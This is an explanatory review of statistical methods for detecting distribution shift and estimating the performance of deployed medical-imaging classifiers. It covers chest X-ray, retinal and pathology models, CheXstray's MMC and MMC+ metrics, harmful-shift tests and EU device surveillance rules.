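An audit of a small labelled sample can miss a rise in the model's error rate when the patient mix changes, as at the hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women each month. Kore and colleagues' figures for this example do not add up, so the ones here are simpler. Suppose the model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women. While 90% of patients are men, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%, and the audit's estimate is correct. If the mix changes to 90% women, the true rate rises to 0.1 × 10%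 + 0.9 × 20% = 19%. But the audit still samples 90 men and 10 women, so its estimate stays at 11% on average.

An alarm would prompt the hospital to change its sample. Giving the women's results more weight would not be enough, because they come from only ten cases and the recalculated error rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Labelling cases from 90 women and 10 men would reduce the standard error to about 4 points.

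The hospital could also avoid the problem without a shift test by labelling 100 randomly chosen patients each month. The sample would then reflect changes in the population, and the measured error rate would average 19%. The hospital would find 17 or more errors in fewer than 5% of months at the old error rate, but in about 73% of months at the new one. The example therefore supports random sampling as much as shift detection.

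Random sampling works less well when errors are rare. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays the AI reported as normal. Suppose one in 200 of these reports is wrong, and the rate then doubles to one in 100. A sample of 100 would contain no errors 61% of the time before the change and 37% of the time after it, so finding no errors would be only weak evidence that the rate had not doubled. A shift test can use every image instead of a small labelled sample, and might give an earlier warning if the cause of the extra errors is visible in the images.

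Software that labels images from radiologists' reports may make more mistakes when the patients change. Kore and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians write more negatively about obese patients, so a rise in obesity might lead the software to mislabel more images. Such mistakes can hide a failing model. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, the model misses 20 of them, and the software wrongly labels the same 20 as healthy. The hospital would count only 80 ill patients and conclude that the model caught 100% of cases instead of 80%. After an alarm, staff would know to check some of the labels by hand. The performance figures in Kore and colleagues' own study call for the same caution because software took its labels from reports too, although the team had earlier validated the method on the hospital's data.

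When labels are prompt and perfect, Kore and colleagues accept that shift detection does not make patients safer. If performance has changed, the labels already show it, and the shift test can only help explain why. If performance has not changed, a detected shift shows that the model works on a wider range of patients than before. They compare this to drug safety. Companies usually test a new drug on a narrower group than the one that will take it, and regulators increasingly ask them to track side effects across the whole population after approval.

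A shift may make the old validation study irrelevant, but a hospital with good new labels can use them to measure the model's performance again. The case for investigating every shift is therefore strongest for hospitals that have few labels or reason to doubt the ones they have.

### From the alarm to a decision

Koch and colleagues describe how a manufacturer could handle an alarm under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017. Article 83 requires every manufacturer to run a surveillance system that collects and analyses data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime, and Article 84 requires a written plan for it. In their proposal, the manufacturer of an eye-screening product would collect the images clinics feed into it, subject to data protection rules, and regularly compare them with the images from the product's validation study.

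A significant difference would trigger an alert and start the procedure in the plan. The manufacturer would first look for the cause, such as a change in the patients or the equipment. The test reveals little about the cause, and Kore and colleagues write that no trustworthy automatic method exists for explaining what caused a shift. They add that statisticians dispute the most popular candidate, SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Staff would have to check equipment records, software versions and referral patterns themselves.

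The manufacturer would then review benefits and risks, asking whether clinics are still using the product for its intended purpose and whether the shift could have made it less accurate. The answer may depend on which errors matter most. If a clinic began to see only patients who also had other eye diseases, the accuracy of Koch and colleagues' model across the five grades would fall from 87% to 84%. But the model would catch 82% of referral cases, up from 66%, and wrongly refer 4% of other patients, up from 2%. A screening programme might well prefer the model's performance after this shift.

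The manufacturer may decide that no action is necessary. If action is needed, Article 83 requires the manufacturer to take the appropriate measures and inform the national regulators concerned and, where applicable, the notified body (the organisation that certified the device). Kore and colleagues list a healthcare provider's options, which include re-evaluating the model, retraining it, replacing it and taking it out of use.

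Koch and colleagues would have the manufacturer document every detected shift, including those that led to no action. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the natural place to do this is the periodic safety update report under Article 86. Manufacturers must update this report at least every two years for class IIa devices and at least every year for classes IIb and III. Nash and colleagues mention a class IIb product from Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Its safety report would be due at least every year. For class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, Article 85 requires manufacturers to update their reports only when necessary.

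These articles require manufacturers to monitor performance but do not mention distribution shift or prescribe a test for it. In the United States, AI devices are subject to the same binding rules as other medical devices, including the duty to report adverse events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that manufacturers should generally also have a plan for monitoring performance after sale (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). This guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

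The EU regulation does use statistical significance as a trigger in Article 88, which requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents and expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. That rule concerns events that have already happened to patients, whereas Koch and colleagues would start an inquiry when only the images have changed. They acknowledge that this is more cautious than was common for medical devices before machine learning.

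The process also assumes that the manufacturer runs the test. Koch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the manufacturer has technical knowledge an outside auditor might lack. A hospital that runs its own test needs its own procedure, and Kore and colleagues call for institutions to provide guidance on what to do after an alarm. ECRI (2026), a healthcare nonprofit, announced in December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI representative Marcus Schabacker had urged buyers in November to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

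### The objection that many shifts are harmless

One objection is that many shifts do no harm, so a hospital that investigates all of them will waste much of its effort. Koch and colleagues acknowledge, as an important limitation of their work, that a shift does not necessarily lead to poor performance, and they write that detecting shifts is not sufficient for monitoring a model. But they argue that an alarm only starts an investigation. It alerts the manufacturer that the product may be operating outside the conditions of its validation study, and the investigation is meant to establish whether this matters. The model can stay in use in the meantime, unless there is some other reason to stop it.

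This reply answers the objection that good models will be judged faulty, but the investigations still take work. Some will end quickly, for example when staff find that a faulty export program has been shrinking the images. Others will require new labels. Suppose a clinic wants to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of referral cases Koch and colleagues' model still detects. It would need about 86 images with disease serious enough for referral. Only about 14% of the images in their test set showed such disease, so experts would have to grade about 600 images to find that many. A clinic could do this once a year but perhaps not once a week. Frequent harmless alarms could also lead staff to ignore an alarm that signals a real problem.

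Koch and colleagues expect that their method may be fairly sensitive in practice and that manufacturers may have to adjust the 5% significance threshold. They recommend first trying the method on past shifts that a real product has encountered, which would show how many alarms to expect and how many deserved attention. A stricter threshold would reduce alarms due to chance, but it would do less to prevent alarms about real but trivial differences.

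## The view that the size of the shift should be measured and tracked

A p-value depends on both the size of a change and the number of images. Suppose a model flags 10% of the chest X-rays in a very large reference set and 11% of those in a new batch. The p-value for this one-percentage-point change is about 0.64 if the batch has 200 images and about 0.000002 if it has 20,000.

An alternative is to measure the size of the shift and track it over time. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that does this for chest X-ray models. Each day, the software compares the last 30 days of images with a reference set and plots the result as one point on a line. A large movement in the line is a warning to staff that the model's performance may have changed. Ideally, they would then pause the model while they audit it, though Koch and colleagues would leave it in use.

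### How CheXstray builds its metric

The metric, called multi-modal concordance (MMC), combines three sources of information. One is the metadata stored with each image in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. These include the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray beam, the machine's manufacturer, the exposure, and the number of bits stored for each pixel.

The image features come from a variational autoencoder, which resembles an ordinary autoencoder but encodes each image as a probability distribution. This encourages similar images to have similar features. Soin and colleagues trained theirs on local X-rays to produce 128 numbers per image.

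The third source is the monitored model's outputs. The software uses the raw scores because gradual change is harder to see in yes-or-no answers. If a model flags images that score above 0.5 and a patient group's typical score slowly rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the number of flags may barely change.

For each component, the software computes one number that measures the difference between the 30-day batch and the reference set. For continuous values, such as age, this is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. For categories, such as sex, it is the chi-square statistic, the sum over all categories of the squared difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. Soin and colleagues ignored the p-values of both tests, which they found noisy.

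The chi-square statistic grows with the number of images even when the proportions stay the same. If half of the reference patients are women and 55% of the new ones are, the statistic is 1.5 for 150 images and 25 for 2,500. To make busy and quiet months comparable, the software draws 2,500 images at random from each batch, with replacement, and computes the statistic. It does this 20 times and averages the results.

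Resampling does not add information, however. If 55% of the 150 patients in a quiet month happen to be women, all 20 samples will contain about 55% women. The average batch in CheXstray's test year had about 950 images, and a batch of 150 would typically differ from the true proportion by about 2.5 times as much as a batch of that size, by chance. Soin and colleagues skipped any batch with fewer than 150 exams.

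The components also have different scales. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic cannot exceed 1, while a chi-square statistic has no upper limit. The software therefore standardises each component against its normal fluctuation, using 30-day windows from a period when the model worked well. It then multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up:

MMC(ω) = Σᵢ αᵢ (ψᵢ(ω) − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ

Here ω is the batch, and ψᵢ(ω) is the averaged statistic for component i. The symbols ζᵢ and ηᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that statistic in the normal windows, and αᵢ is the weight.

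Suppose a monitor has only two components, patient age and the model's pneumonia score. In normal months, the statistic for age averages 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the statistic for the pneumonia score averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. This month they are 0.07 and 0.09. The age statistic is 3 standard deviations above its normal average, and the pneumonia score statistic is 2 above. With weights of 0.2 for age and 0.8 for the score, the sum is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. CheXstray reverses the sign because MMC measures similarity, so MMC is −2.2. In a normal month it would be close to 0.

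### Weights that depend on performance

Some changes affect the model's performance more than others, so Soin and colleagues weighted each component by how closely it tracked that performance in the validation data. They divided the data into 30-day windows, calculated the correlation between each component and the model's AUROC across those windows, and used the absolute value of the correlation as the weight.

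The model performed well throughout the validation period, so the team could have learned little about what accompanies failure from these windows alone. They therefore added hard cases, which were images the model had scored low although they showed a finding and images it had scored high although they did not.

This procedure links the metric to performance, but only for the kind of failure the team created. The weights favour components that change when hard cases become more common. A new scanner might harm the model in a way that affects other components, whose weights could be close to zero.

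Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the relation. If the model does better when patients are younger than usual, age will receive a positive weight, and MMC will fall in a month with many young patients even though AUROC has risen. A fall in MMC can therefore accompany either an improvement or a deterioration in performance.

### Three simulated failures

The team tested the metric on PadChest, a public, time-ordered collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They trained the model's final layers on images from before 2013, used images from 2013 as the reference, and replayed those from 2014 as if they were arriving day by day.

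The main experiment replaced every image from 1 June 2014 onwards with a random draw from a pool of hard cases. AUROC and MMC both fell, and fell further when the pool contained only the hardest cases. The lines for the different pools lay close together with equal weights but were clearly separated with performance-based weights.

The team had chosen the weights using hard cases of the same kind, so their success is less impressive than it looks. The images were new, so the experiment shows that the weights carried over from one year to the next. But selecting images by their scores also changes the distribution of scores directly. If someone keeps only the highest-scoring quarter of the images without a given finding, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for that group is 75 percentage points, which a monitor that tracks scores would almost certainly detect. Real failures may not change the scores.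 For example, a model that flags 10 patients in every 100 might go from 10 correct flags to 5 without any change in its outputs.

The other two experiments did not select images by score. In one, the team simulated a broken filter that let lateral (side-view) X-rays into the stream of a model trained only on frontal views. AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and MMC fell to about −4. When the team removed the frontal views, AUROC fell to about 0.75 and MMC to about −8. MMC tracked performance well here, although counting the views recorded in the image files would also have revealed the fault.

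In the last experiment, the team added three children's X-rays for every original image, and later used only children's X-rays. These images had no metadata, so the metric, MMC, relied on image features and model outputs. The model's AUROC for pneumonia had swung between about 0.7 and 0.9 even before the change. Once the children's images entered the stream, AUROC stayed below its level on the unmodified stream, but MMC fell much more sharply than AUROC did.

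Soin and colleagues consider this strong reaction desirable because chest X-ray models are not usually approved for children, and staff should know if a model is being given children's images. This is a good reason for an alarm, but like Koch and colleagues' argument, it does not depend on a loss of accuracy. A given fall in MMC evidently does not correspond to a fixed loss of AUROC.

In the conference version of *CheXstray*, Merkow and colleagues (2023) nevertheless call the metric "a strong proxy for ground truth performance". Dombrowski and colleagues more cautiously conclude that changes in a model's inputs and outputs can be useful signs of a possible decline in performance. The cautious reading better fits evidence from three large, artificial shifts. Soin and colleagues warn that PadChest is a highly curated collection, which may explain why the model stayed so stable in the unmodified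 stream.

### What MMC+ changed

MMC+, the successor to MMC, measures distance instead of similarity, so it rises as the images change. It also replaces the test statistics with the Hellinger distance for categories and the Wasserstein distance for continuous values. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the proportions in the two groups and always lies between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the values in one group would have to move to reproduce the other.

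If the reference values are 0 and 1 and the new values are 2 and 3, the Wasserstein distance is 2. If the new values are 200 and 300, it is 249.5. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 1 in both cases, because it reaches its maximum once the two groups no longer overlap. The Wasserstein distance can also compare groups in which each item is a list of numbers, so MMC+ needs only one distance for all the image features and one for all the model's outputs.

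MMC+ also uses a different encoder from CheXstray. Each hospital using CheXstray would have to train its own variational autoencoder, which takes computing power and preparation. MMC+ uses MedImageInsight, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). MedImageInsight turns each image into 1,024 numbers without local training, and the developers of MMC+ expect it to capture more detail.

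MMC+ also draws a band around its line. For each component, the software records the largest and smallest distances found in 20 resamples. It then applies the formula to all the largest distances to get the top of the band, and to all the smallest to get the bottom. A wide band is a sign that the batch may have been too small for a reliable measurement.

The weights now depend much less on performance. Metadata, image features and model outputs each receive one third of the total. Correlation with AUROC in the reference period determines only how the metadata's third is divided among 17 attributes.

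That division can give very little weight to a medically important attribute. The direction of the beam received a weight of 0.0008, the smallest of the 17, while the number of bits per pixel received 0.0458, the largest. Direction matters because the heart looks larger when the beam passes from front to back. Suppose the share of front-to-back images doubles from 20% to 40%. The Hellinger distance is then 0.156, about 35 standard deviations above its normal level, yet this attribute adds only 0.03 to MMC+. With equal weights for all 17 attributes, it would add 0.7. At Massachusetts General Hospital, a model's AUROC for enlarged hearts fell markedly in 2020 when the share of front-to-back images rose by about this much.

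The weight was probably so low because the mix of directions hardly varied during the reference period, which made any correlation hard to detect. MMC+ could still detect such a change through the image features, which have a much larger weight.

### What a value of 10 means

An MMC+ value of 10 or more counts as outside the normal range. A hospital can fix this limit before any new images arrive, because the standardisation determines the scale. In the reference windows, each standardised component has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights add up to 1, so MMC+ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at most 1 in those windows.

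Cantelli's inequality then limits how often a value of 10 can occur by chance. For any distribution, the probability of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), which is 1/101, or about 1%, when k = 10. If the values were normally distributed, the probability would be practically zero.

The bound is only as reliable as the estimates of the mean and standard deviation. At Massachusetts General Hospital, these came from October to December 2019. Those three months contain about 60 overlapping 30-day windows but only three that do not overlap, so the estimates rest on very little independent data. They also include no spring or summer, so an ordinary seasonal change could look far more unusual than it is.

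A high limit also makes the metric slow to react when only one component changes. In the reference period, the distance for image features averaged 0.088 with a standard deviation of 0.0023. Since image features have a weight of one third, their distance would have to rise by 30 standard deviations, to about 0.157, to bring MMC+ to 10 on its own.

An MMC+ value of 10 also does not represent the same amount of change at every hospital. The developers chose distances partly to separate the size of a shift from the number of images, but dividing by normal fluctuation makes the result depend on the number of images again. If most of the fluctuation is due to chance, a hospital with four times as many images per window will have a standard deviation about half as large, so the same change of scanner would produce an MMC+ value at least twice as high.

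The developers interpret a high MMC+ value as a sign that performance has become hard to predict and that the hospital should pay for an audit, not as a direct prediction of worse performance. At Massachusetts General Hospital, high values coincided with better performance on some findings and worse on others.

After an audit, once staff have corrected any problems, the hospital can use images from the audited period as a new reference set and recalculate the means, standard deviations and weights. The line then returns to its normal range. The audit should come first, because resetting the reference set without one would silence the alarm even if the model were still making more errors.

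## The view that only shifts that raise errors deserve an alarm

The mixed MMC+ results at Massachusetts General Hospital show that the size of a shift is a poor guide to whether a model is making more errors. A hospital that worries mainly about errors could monitor those instead, or the best available estimate of them, and ignore every other change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue for this approach in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They call a shift harmful if it worsens a chosen performance measure by more than a set tolerance, and benign otherwise. They argue that only harmful shifts should trigger an alarm, whatever their cause.

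### The case for ignoring harmless shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example of a benign shift that can be adapted to medicine. Suppose the features of ill and healthy patients lie so far apart that a model with a boundary halfway between them misclassifies only 2.3% of each group. If the share of ill patients falls from 70% to 30%, a two-sample test will detect the change, given enough images. But the model's error rate is still 2.3%, so an investigation would find nothing to fix.

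Most shifts may well be harmless. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) created 7,273 shifts in four collections of tabular data, such as house prices and credit records, by bringing back kinds of cases that they had mostly or entirely left out of the models' training. These shifts targeted the models' weak spots, yet only 1,218 (17%) raised the average error enough for a monitor with the true labels to detect it. The proportion in hospitals could be quite different.

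Needless alarms cost money, delay the use of a model that works and can lead staff to ignore later alarms. Patients may also receive worse care if an alarm keeps a model out of their hospital, as Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) warn in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*.

This view also changes what counts as a false alarm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, counts alarms about real but benign shifts as false. It labels a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 percentage points among 1,280 cases, the largest drop that the study attributes to chance. That limit depends on the number of cases. With 100 cases it would be about 17 points, so a shift that lowered accuracy by 15 points would count as benign. A hospital would do better to decide on medical grounds how large a drop to tolerate.

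### Tracking errors when some labels arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needs correct labels for at least some new cases, though the labels may arrive late. The hospital first chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong each prediction is. The loss must have an upper limit, like the squared difference in the Brier score. AUROC cannot be used directly because it compares pairs of patients instead of scoring each one.

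The software uses labelled reference images to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's normal average loss. As new labels arrive, it computes a lower confidence bound on the average loss during deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, meaning that with high probability they are all correct at once, so the hospital can check after every label without inflating the false alarm rate.

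Suppose the model was wrong on 100 of 1,000 reference images. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 14.3% on its error rate at 97.5% confidence. A tolerance of 5 points raises the alarm limit to 19.3%. If the hospital has labels for 300 new images, the lower bound on the new error rate is 7.8 points below the observed rate, even if the bound only has to be valid for a single check. The model would therefore have to be wrong on more than 27% of the new images to trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that account for the variance of the losses, but detecting small increases in error still requires many labels.

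The method works for any kind of shift, including concept shift, because it measures errors directly. But it requires the labelled cases to be representative of all cases. If only patients who had a biopsy receive a definite diagnosis, the method tracks the error rate only among those patients.

A long period of good performance can also delay an alarm, because when the data may keep changing, the method tracks the average loss since monitoring began. If the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 images and 20% afterwards, this average takes another 1,000 images to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step to catch late changes sooner, although running so many tests will eventually produce false alarms.

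*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the number of expert labels needed. A second AI model labels all the new images, and experts label a few. The software estimates the monitored model's error rate using the AI labels, then corrects this estimate using the expert labels.

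Suppose the monitored model disagrees with the AI labels on 12% of 1,000 images. Experts also label 50 other images, on which the model is wrong 20% of the time according to the experts and 14% according to the AI labels. The AI labels therefore understate the error rate by about 6 points, and adding these to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 18%. If the 50 images are a random sample of the new ones, this estimate is right on average however bad the AI labels are, although bad labels make it noisier.

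Zhang and colleagues report that their method monitors faster and more accurately than earlier ones, but they tested it on general image classification, language models and telecommunications, not medical images. For a hospital that can label a few images each month, it is probably the most attractive of the harm-targeted methods, because its control of false alarms does not depend on how errors relate to unlabelled data.

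### Training classifiers to disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues' method, the Detectron, uses no new labels. It relies on the idea that if a second classifier can match the model on the training images but give different answers on the new batch, the training images do not determine those answers, and the model may be wrong.

The software trains a second model, of the same type as the monitored one, to classify the training images correctly and to disagree with the monitored model on the new images. For a batch of 50 images, each disagreement counts 1/51 as much as a correct answer on a training image. Disagreeing on the whole batch therefore counts less than one correct training answer, so training favors accuracy over disagreement. The software then removes the images on which the two models disagreed and repeats the process with the rest of the batch, training up to five such models in total.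 The test statistic is the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed with the monitored model.

To find out how much disagreement is normal, the software repeats the procedure on 100 random sets of unseen reference images, each as large as the batch. It raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of disagreement on those sets. The calibration can require up to 500 short training runs, but the hospital can do it in advance, and each new batch then needs up to five runs.

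One 2022 experiment tested the Detectron on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, each labelled as containing tumour or not. With 10 images from an unfamiliar hospital, the Detectron detected the shift in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for an MMD test with a deep kernel and 16% for an output-based test. With 50 images, the output-based test reached 87%, so the Detectron's advantage was mainly in small batches.

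However, all the shifts in the main experiments had reduced the models' performance. The results show that the Detectron detects harmful shifts and rarely raises an alarm when nothing has changed, but they do not show that it avoids alarms for harmless shifts. Similarly, Ginsberg and colleagues prove that unusually high disagreement implies a shift, but not that the shift causes errors. A rival model can be trained to disagree with the monitored model on unfamiliar images even when the monitored model is right about them.

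The Detectron also relies on an unchanged relation between images and labels, so it cannot detect concept shift. If the type of model is very flexible, the rivals may learn to disagree on almost any image, including reference images, which leaves no difference to detect. The procedure also requires the original training images, which a hospital that bought its model may not have.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, a successor that does not need the training images once monitoring begins. The paper gives guarantees, under certain assumptions, that D3M detects harmful shifts and rarely reacts to harmless ones. It also reports that D3M's detection rate varied more from run to run, so the method needs more careful tuning.

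### Predicting which cases the model gets wrong

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model, the error estimator, on labelled cases to predict how wrong the monitored model will be on each new, unlabelled case. Its predictions can be poor. In the tabular experiments, they usually explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors, but the estimator only has to rank most high-error cases above most low-error ones.

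The software therefore uses the estimator to select cases with high predicted error. It uses labelled reference cases to choose two thresholds, one above which a true error counts as high and one above which a predicted error causes a case to be selected. It considers only pairs of thresholds for which at most 20% of selected cases have a low true error, and picks the pair that catches the largest share of high-error cases. It then tracks the share of new cases selected and raises an alarm when this share exceeds the reference share by more than chance would explain.

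Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference images have a high error, and the selector picks 80 images, 64 of them correctly. In use, it picks 140 of 1,000 images. If no more than 16 of these are false selections, as before, at least 124 images have a high error and the alarm is justified. The method's central assumption is that false selections do not become more common. A new scanner could break this assumption by making easy images resemble difficult ones. If 76 of the 140 selections were false, 64 would still be correct, and the alarm would be false.

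The assumption protects only against false alarms. To detect a harmful shift, the selector must also pick out the new errors. If the estimator gives similar estimates for images of a new disease and images of healthy lungs, the model's errors will increase while the share of images selected stays the same.

In 2024, Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on American census data, with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained a model for each state and applied it to other states and years. Only 1.9% of the selector's alarms were false, but it detected just 48% of the shifts that raised the error rate, so the absence of an alarm did not rule out a harmful shift. Tracking the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts. Amoukou and colleagues also experimented on images, including photographs of celebrities. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues later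 tried a weak version of the selector on chest X-rays in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026).

### Estimating performance from confidence

A classifier's own probabilities can also be used to estimate its performance without labels. If they are calibrated, about 70 of every 100 images given a probability of 0.7 show the disease. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shift* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods that use this idea on chest X-rays.

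Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) treats each score as the probability that the image shows the disease. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 images, with an average score of 0.7, and gives the other 900 an average score of 0.02. CBPE then estimates that 70 of the flagged images and 18 of the others show the disease. The estimated sensitivity is 70 out of 88, or about 80%.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so other methods, such as average threshold confidence (ATC), use labelled reference images to correct the scores. If 60% of flagged reference images really show the disease, the software finds the score that 60% of them exceed. If only 50% of the flagged images in a new batch exceed that score, it estimates that 50% show the disease. The original method used a single threshold to estimate accuracy. Flühmann and colleagues used one threshold for flagged images and another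 for the rest, which lets them estimate other measures too, including sensitivity.

They used three public collections, CheXpertPlus, PadChest and NIH ChestX-ray8, with 112,120 to 223,228 X-rays each. For each collection they trained separate models to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They then estimated each model's performance on unseen images from its own collection and from the other two, and compared the estimates with the true values. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. Precision is the share of flagged images that show the disease.

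| Performance measure | ATC with two thresholds, same collection | ATC with two thresholds, other collections | CBPE, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Specificity | 0.2 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Sensitivity | 4.0 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Precision | 0.9 | 14.8 | 47.6 |

Flühmann and colleagues call their estimates reliable, but the word suits their estimates of accuracy and specificity better than the others. Their sensitivity estimates were off by an average of 10.5 points, nearly as much as the 12-point gap between White patients and the full test set in Koch and colleagues' retinal study. A monitor with errors this large could easily miss such a gap or report one that did not exist.

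The team also created two artificial shifts. In one, they added white bars to the sides of some X-rays so that the bars usually matched the presence of fluid in the training images. The model learned to rely on the bars. When the team made mismatched images more common, performance fell. The estimates also fell but remained too high, which is more dangerous for a safety monitor than estimating too low.

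The other experiment varied the share of patients with fluid from 5% to 95%; the original share was 38%. Every method produced large errors on some measures. To see why, suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and 40% of patients are ill. Then 84% of flagged patients and 13% of the others are ill, so a calibrated model will give the two groups scores of 0.84 and 0.13. If the share of ill patients drops to 5%, only 30% of flagged patients are ill, but their scores are still 0.84. CBPE would still estimate precision at 84%, missing the fall to 30%, and would estimate sensitivity at 50% when it is still 80%.

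Scores are also a poor guide when images are unfamiliar, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about them. Roschewitz (2023) explains in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that a classifier's probabilities reflect how much the classes overlap, but do not properly reflect whether the model has seen that type of image before.

Newer methods estimate model performance more accurately. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, designed mainly for acquisition shifts in medical imaging, where one class is often much rarer than the other. It reduced the error in estimated classification accuracy by 36.4% compared with existing methods. Its developers say it can support safe deployment but doesn't guarantee it. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki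 and colleagues (2025) propose a similar estimator for tabular data because they think detecting a shift doesn't adequately measure its effects.

### Two pathology sites with opposite results

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, directly compared image tests with model confidence. They studied PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts. It classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of tumour tissue and one of normal tissue.

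Their reference set was 33,560 Camelyon17 images from three hospitals that used the same scanner. Two other hospitals, each with a different scanner, supplied the new images. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital, half tumour and half normal. They measured each batch's distance from the reference set and divided it by the typical distance for reference batches of the same size.

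Both hospitals' images differed greatly from the reference set. MMD was about 25 times its normal value at each. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features usually vary, was about 130 times normal at the first hospital and 270 times at the second. But the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the second, where the shift was about as large by MMD and larger by Mahalanobis distance.

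Confidence moved in the same direction as performance. Guan and Zhou measured confidence as twice the average distance of the predicted probabilities from 0.5, so a completely undecided model scores 0 and a completely certain one scores 1. Confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the first hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the second. They recommend using an image test for early warning and confidence to judge whether performance has suffered.

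Each hospital's 20 batches share one scanner and one set of patients, so the study compares only two shifts. It shows that a large image shift can be harmless, which takes only one example, but two shifts are too few to establish how often falling confidence accompanies falling performance. A confidence index can also mislead. If a model's scores for an ill and a healthy patient fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1, the index falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but AUROC stays at 1. If the model instead gives the ill patient 0.05 and the healthy one 0.95, the index rises to 0.9 although both predictions are badly wrong.

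### The price of monitoring harm without labels

Without new labels, a monitor can infer errors only by assuming how they relate to what it can observe. Leest and colleagues note that the usual assumption is that the images may change but their relation to the correct labels does not. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) also acknowledges that label-free estimation is feasible only with additional constraints, and a mathematical proof shows that no label-free method works for every shift.

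Importance weighting, which Leest and colleagues describe, relies on such an assumption to estimate the error rate without labels for the new images. It gives more weight to the kinds of reference cases that have become more common. The earlier model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women. If the share of women rises from 10% to 90%, the software gives each woman in the reference set 9 times her original weight and each man one ninth of his. The estimated error rate then rises correctly from 11% to 19%. But if a new scanner also doubles the error rate for women to 40%, the true overall rate is 37%, while an estimate that weights only by sex stays at 19%.

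A hospital can examine some foreseeable shifts in advance. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes using synthetic versions of images to simulate shifts such as a change of scanner. On chest X-rays, the simulated changes in performance correlated at 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. The effects of changes in patient demographics were harder to predict than those of a change of scanner. The method could help a hospital that is about to replace a scanner, but not one that doesn't know what has changed.

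Unlabelled images cannot show that the assumption behind a harm monitor still holds, so a lack of alarms may mean that the monitor has stopped working. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend running shift detection alongside performance estimation and identifying the type of shift. One of them, Lisa Koch, also led the retinal study that recommends investigating every significant shift. If a test detected a change in prevalence, for example, staff would know to distrust the confidence-based estimates and label a random sample of new images.

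## Which changes show in the images and which in the model's outputs

Flühmann and colleagues recommend identifying the type of a shift, and for this a hospital needs tests that respond differently to different types. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the output-based test is better at detecting changes in prevalence, while the feature-based test is better at detecting changes in the patients or scanners.

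### Three kinds of image and 200 repetitions

The researchers took chest X-rays from PadChest, which contains images from two scanners, and mammograms from EMBED, an American collection with images from six. They pooled retinal images from three public collections from India, France and the United States, ranging from high-quality photographs to phone pictures. A longer version of the paper adds a second collection of chest X-rays, RSNA Pneumonia. The monitored models' tasks were to detect pneumonia on the X-rays, sort mammograms into four classes of breast density, and identify retinal photographs that showed diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral.

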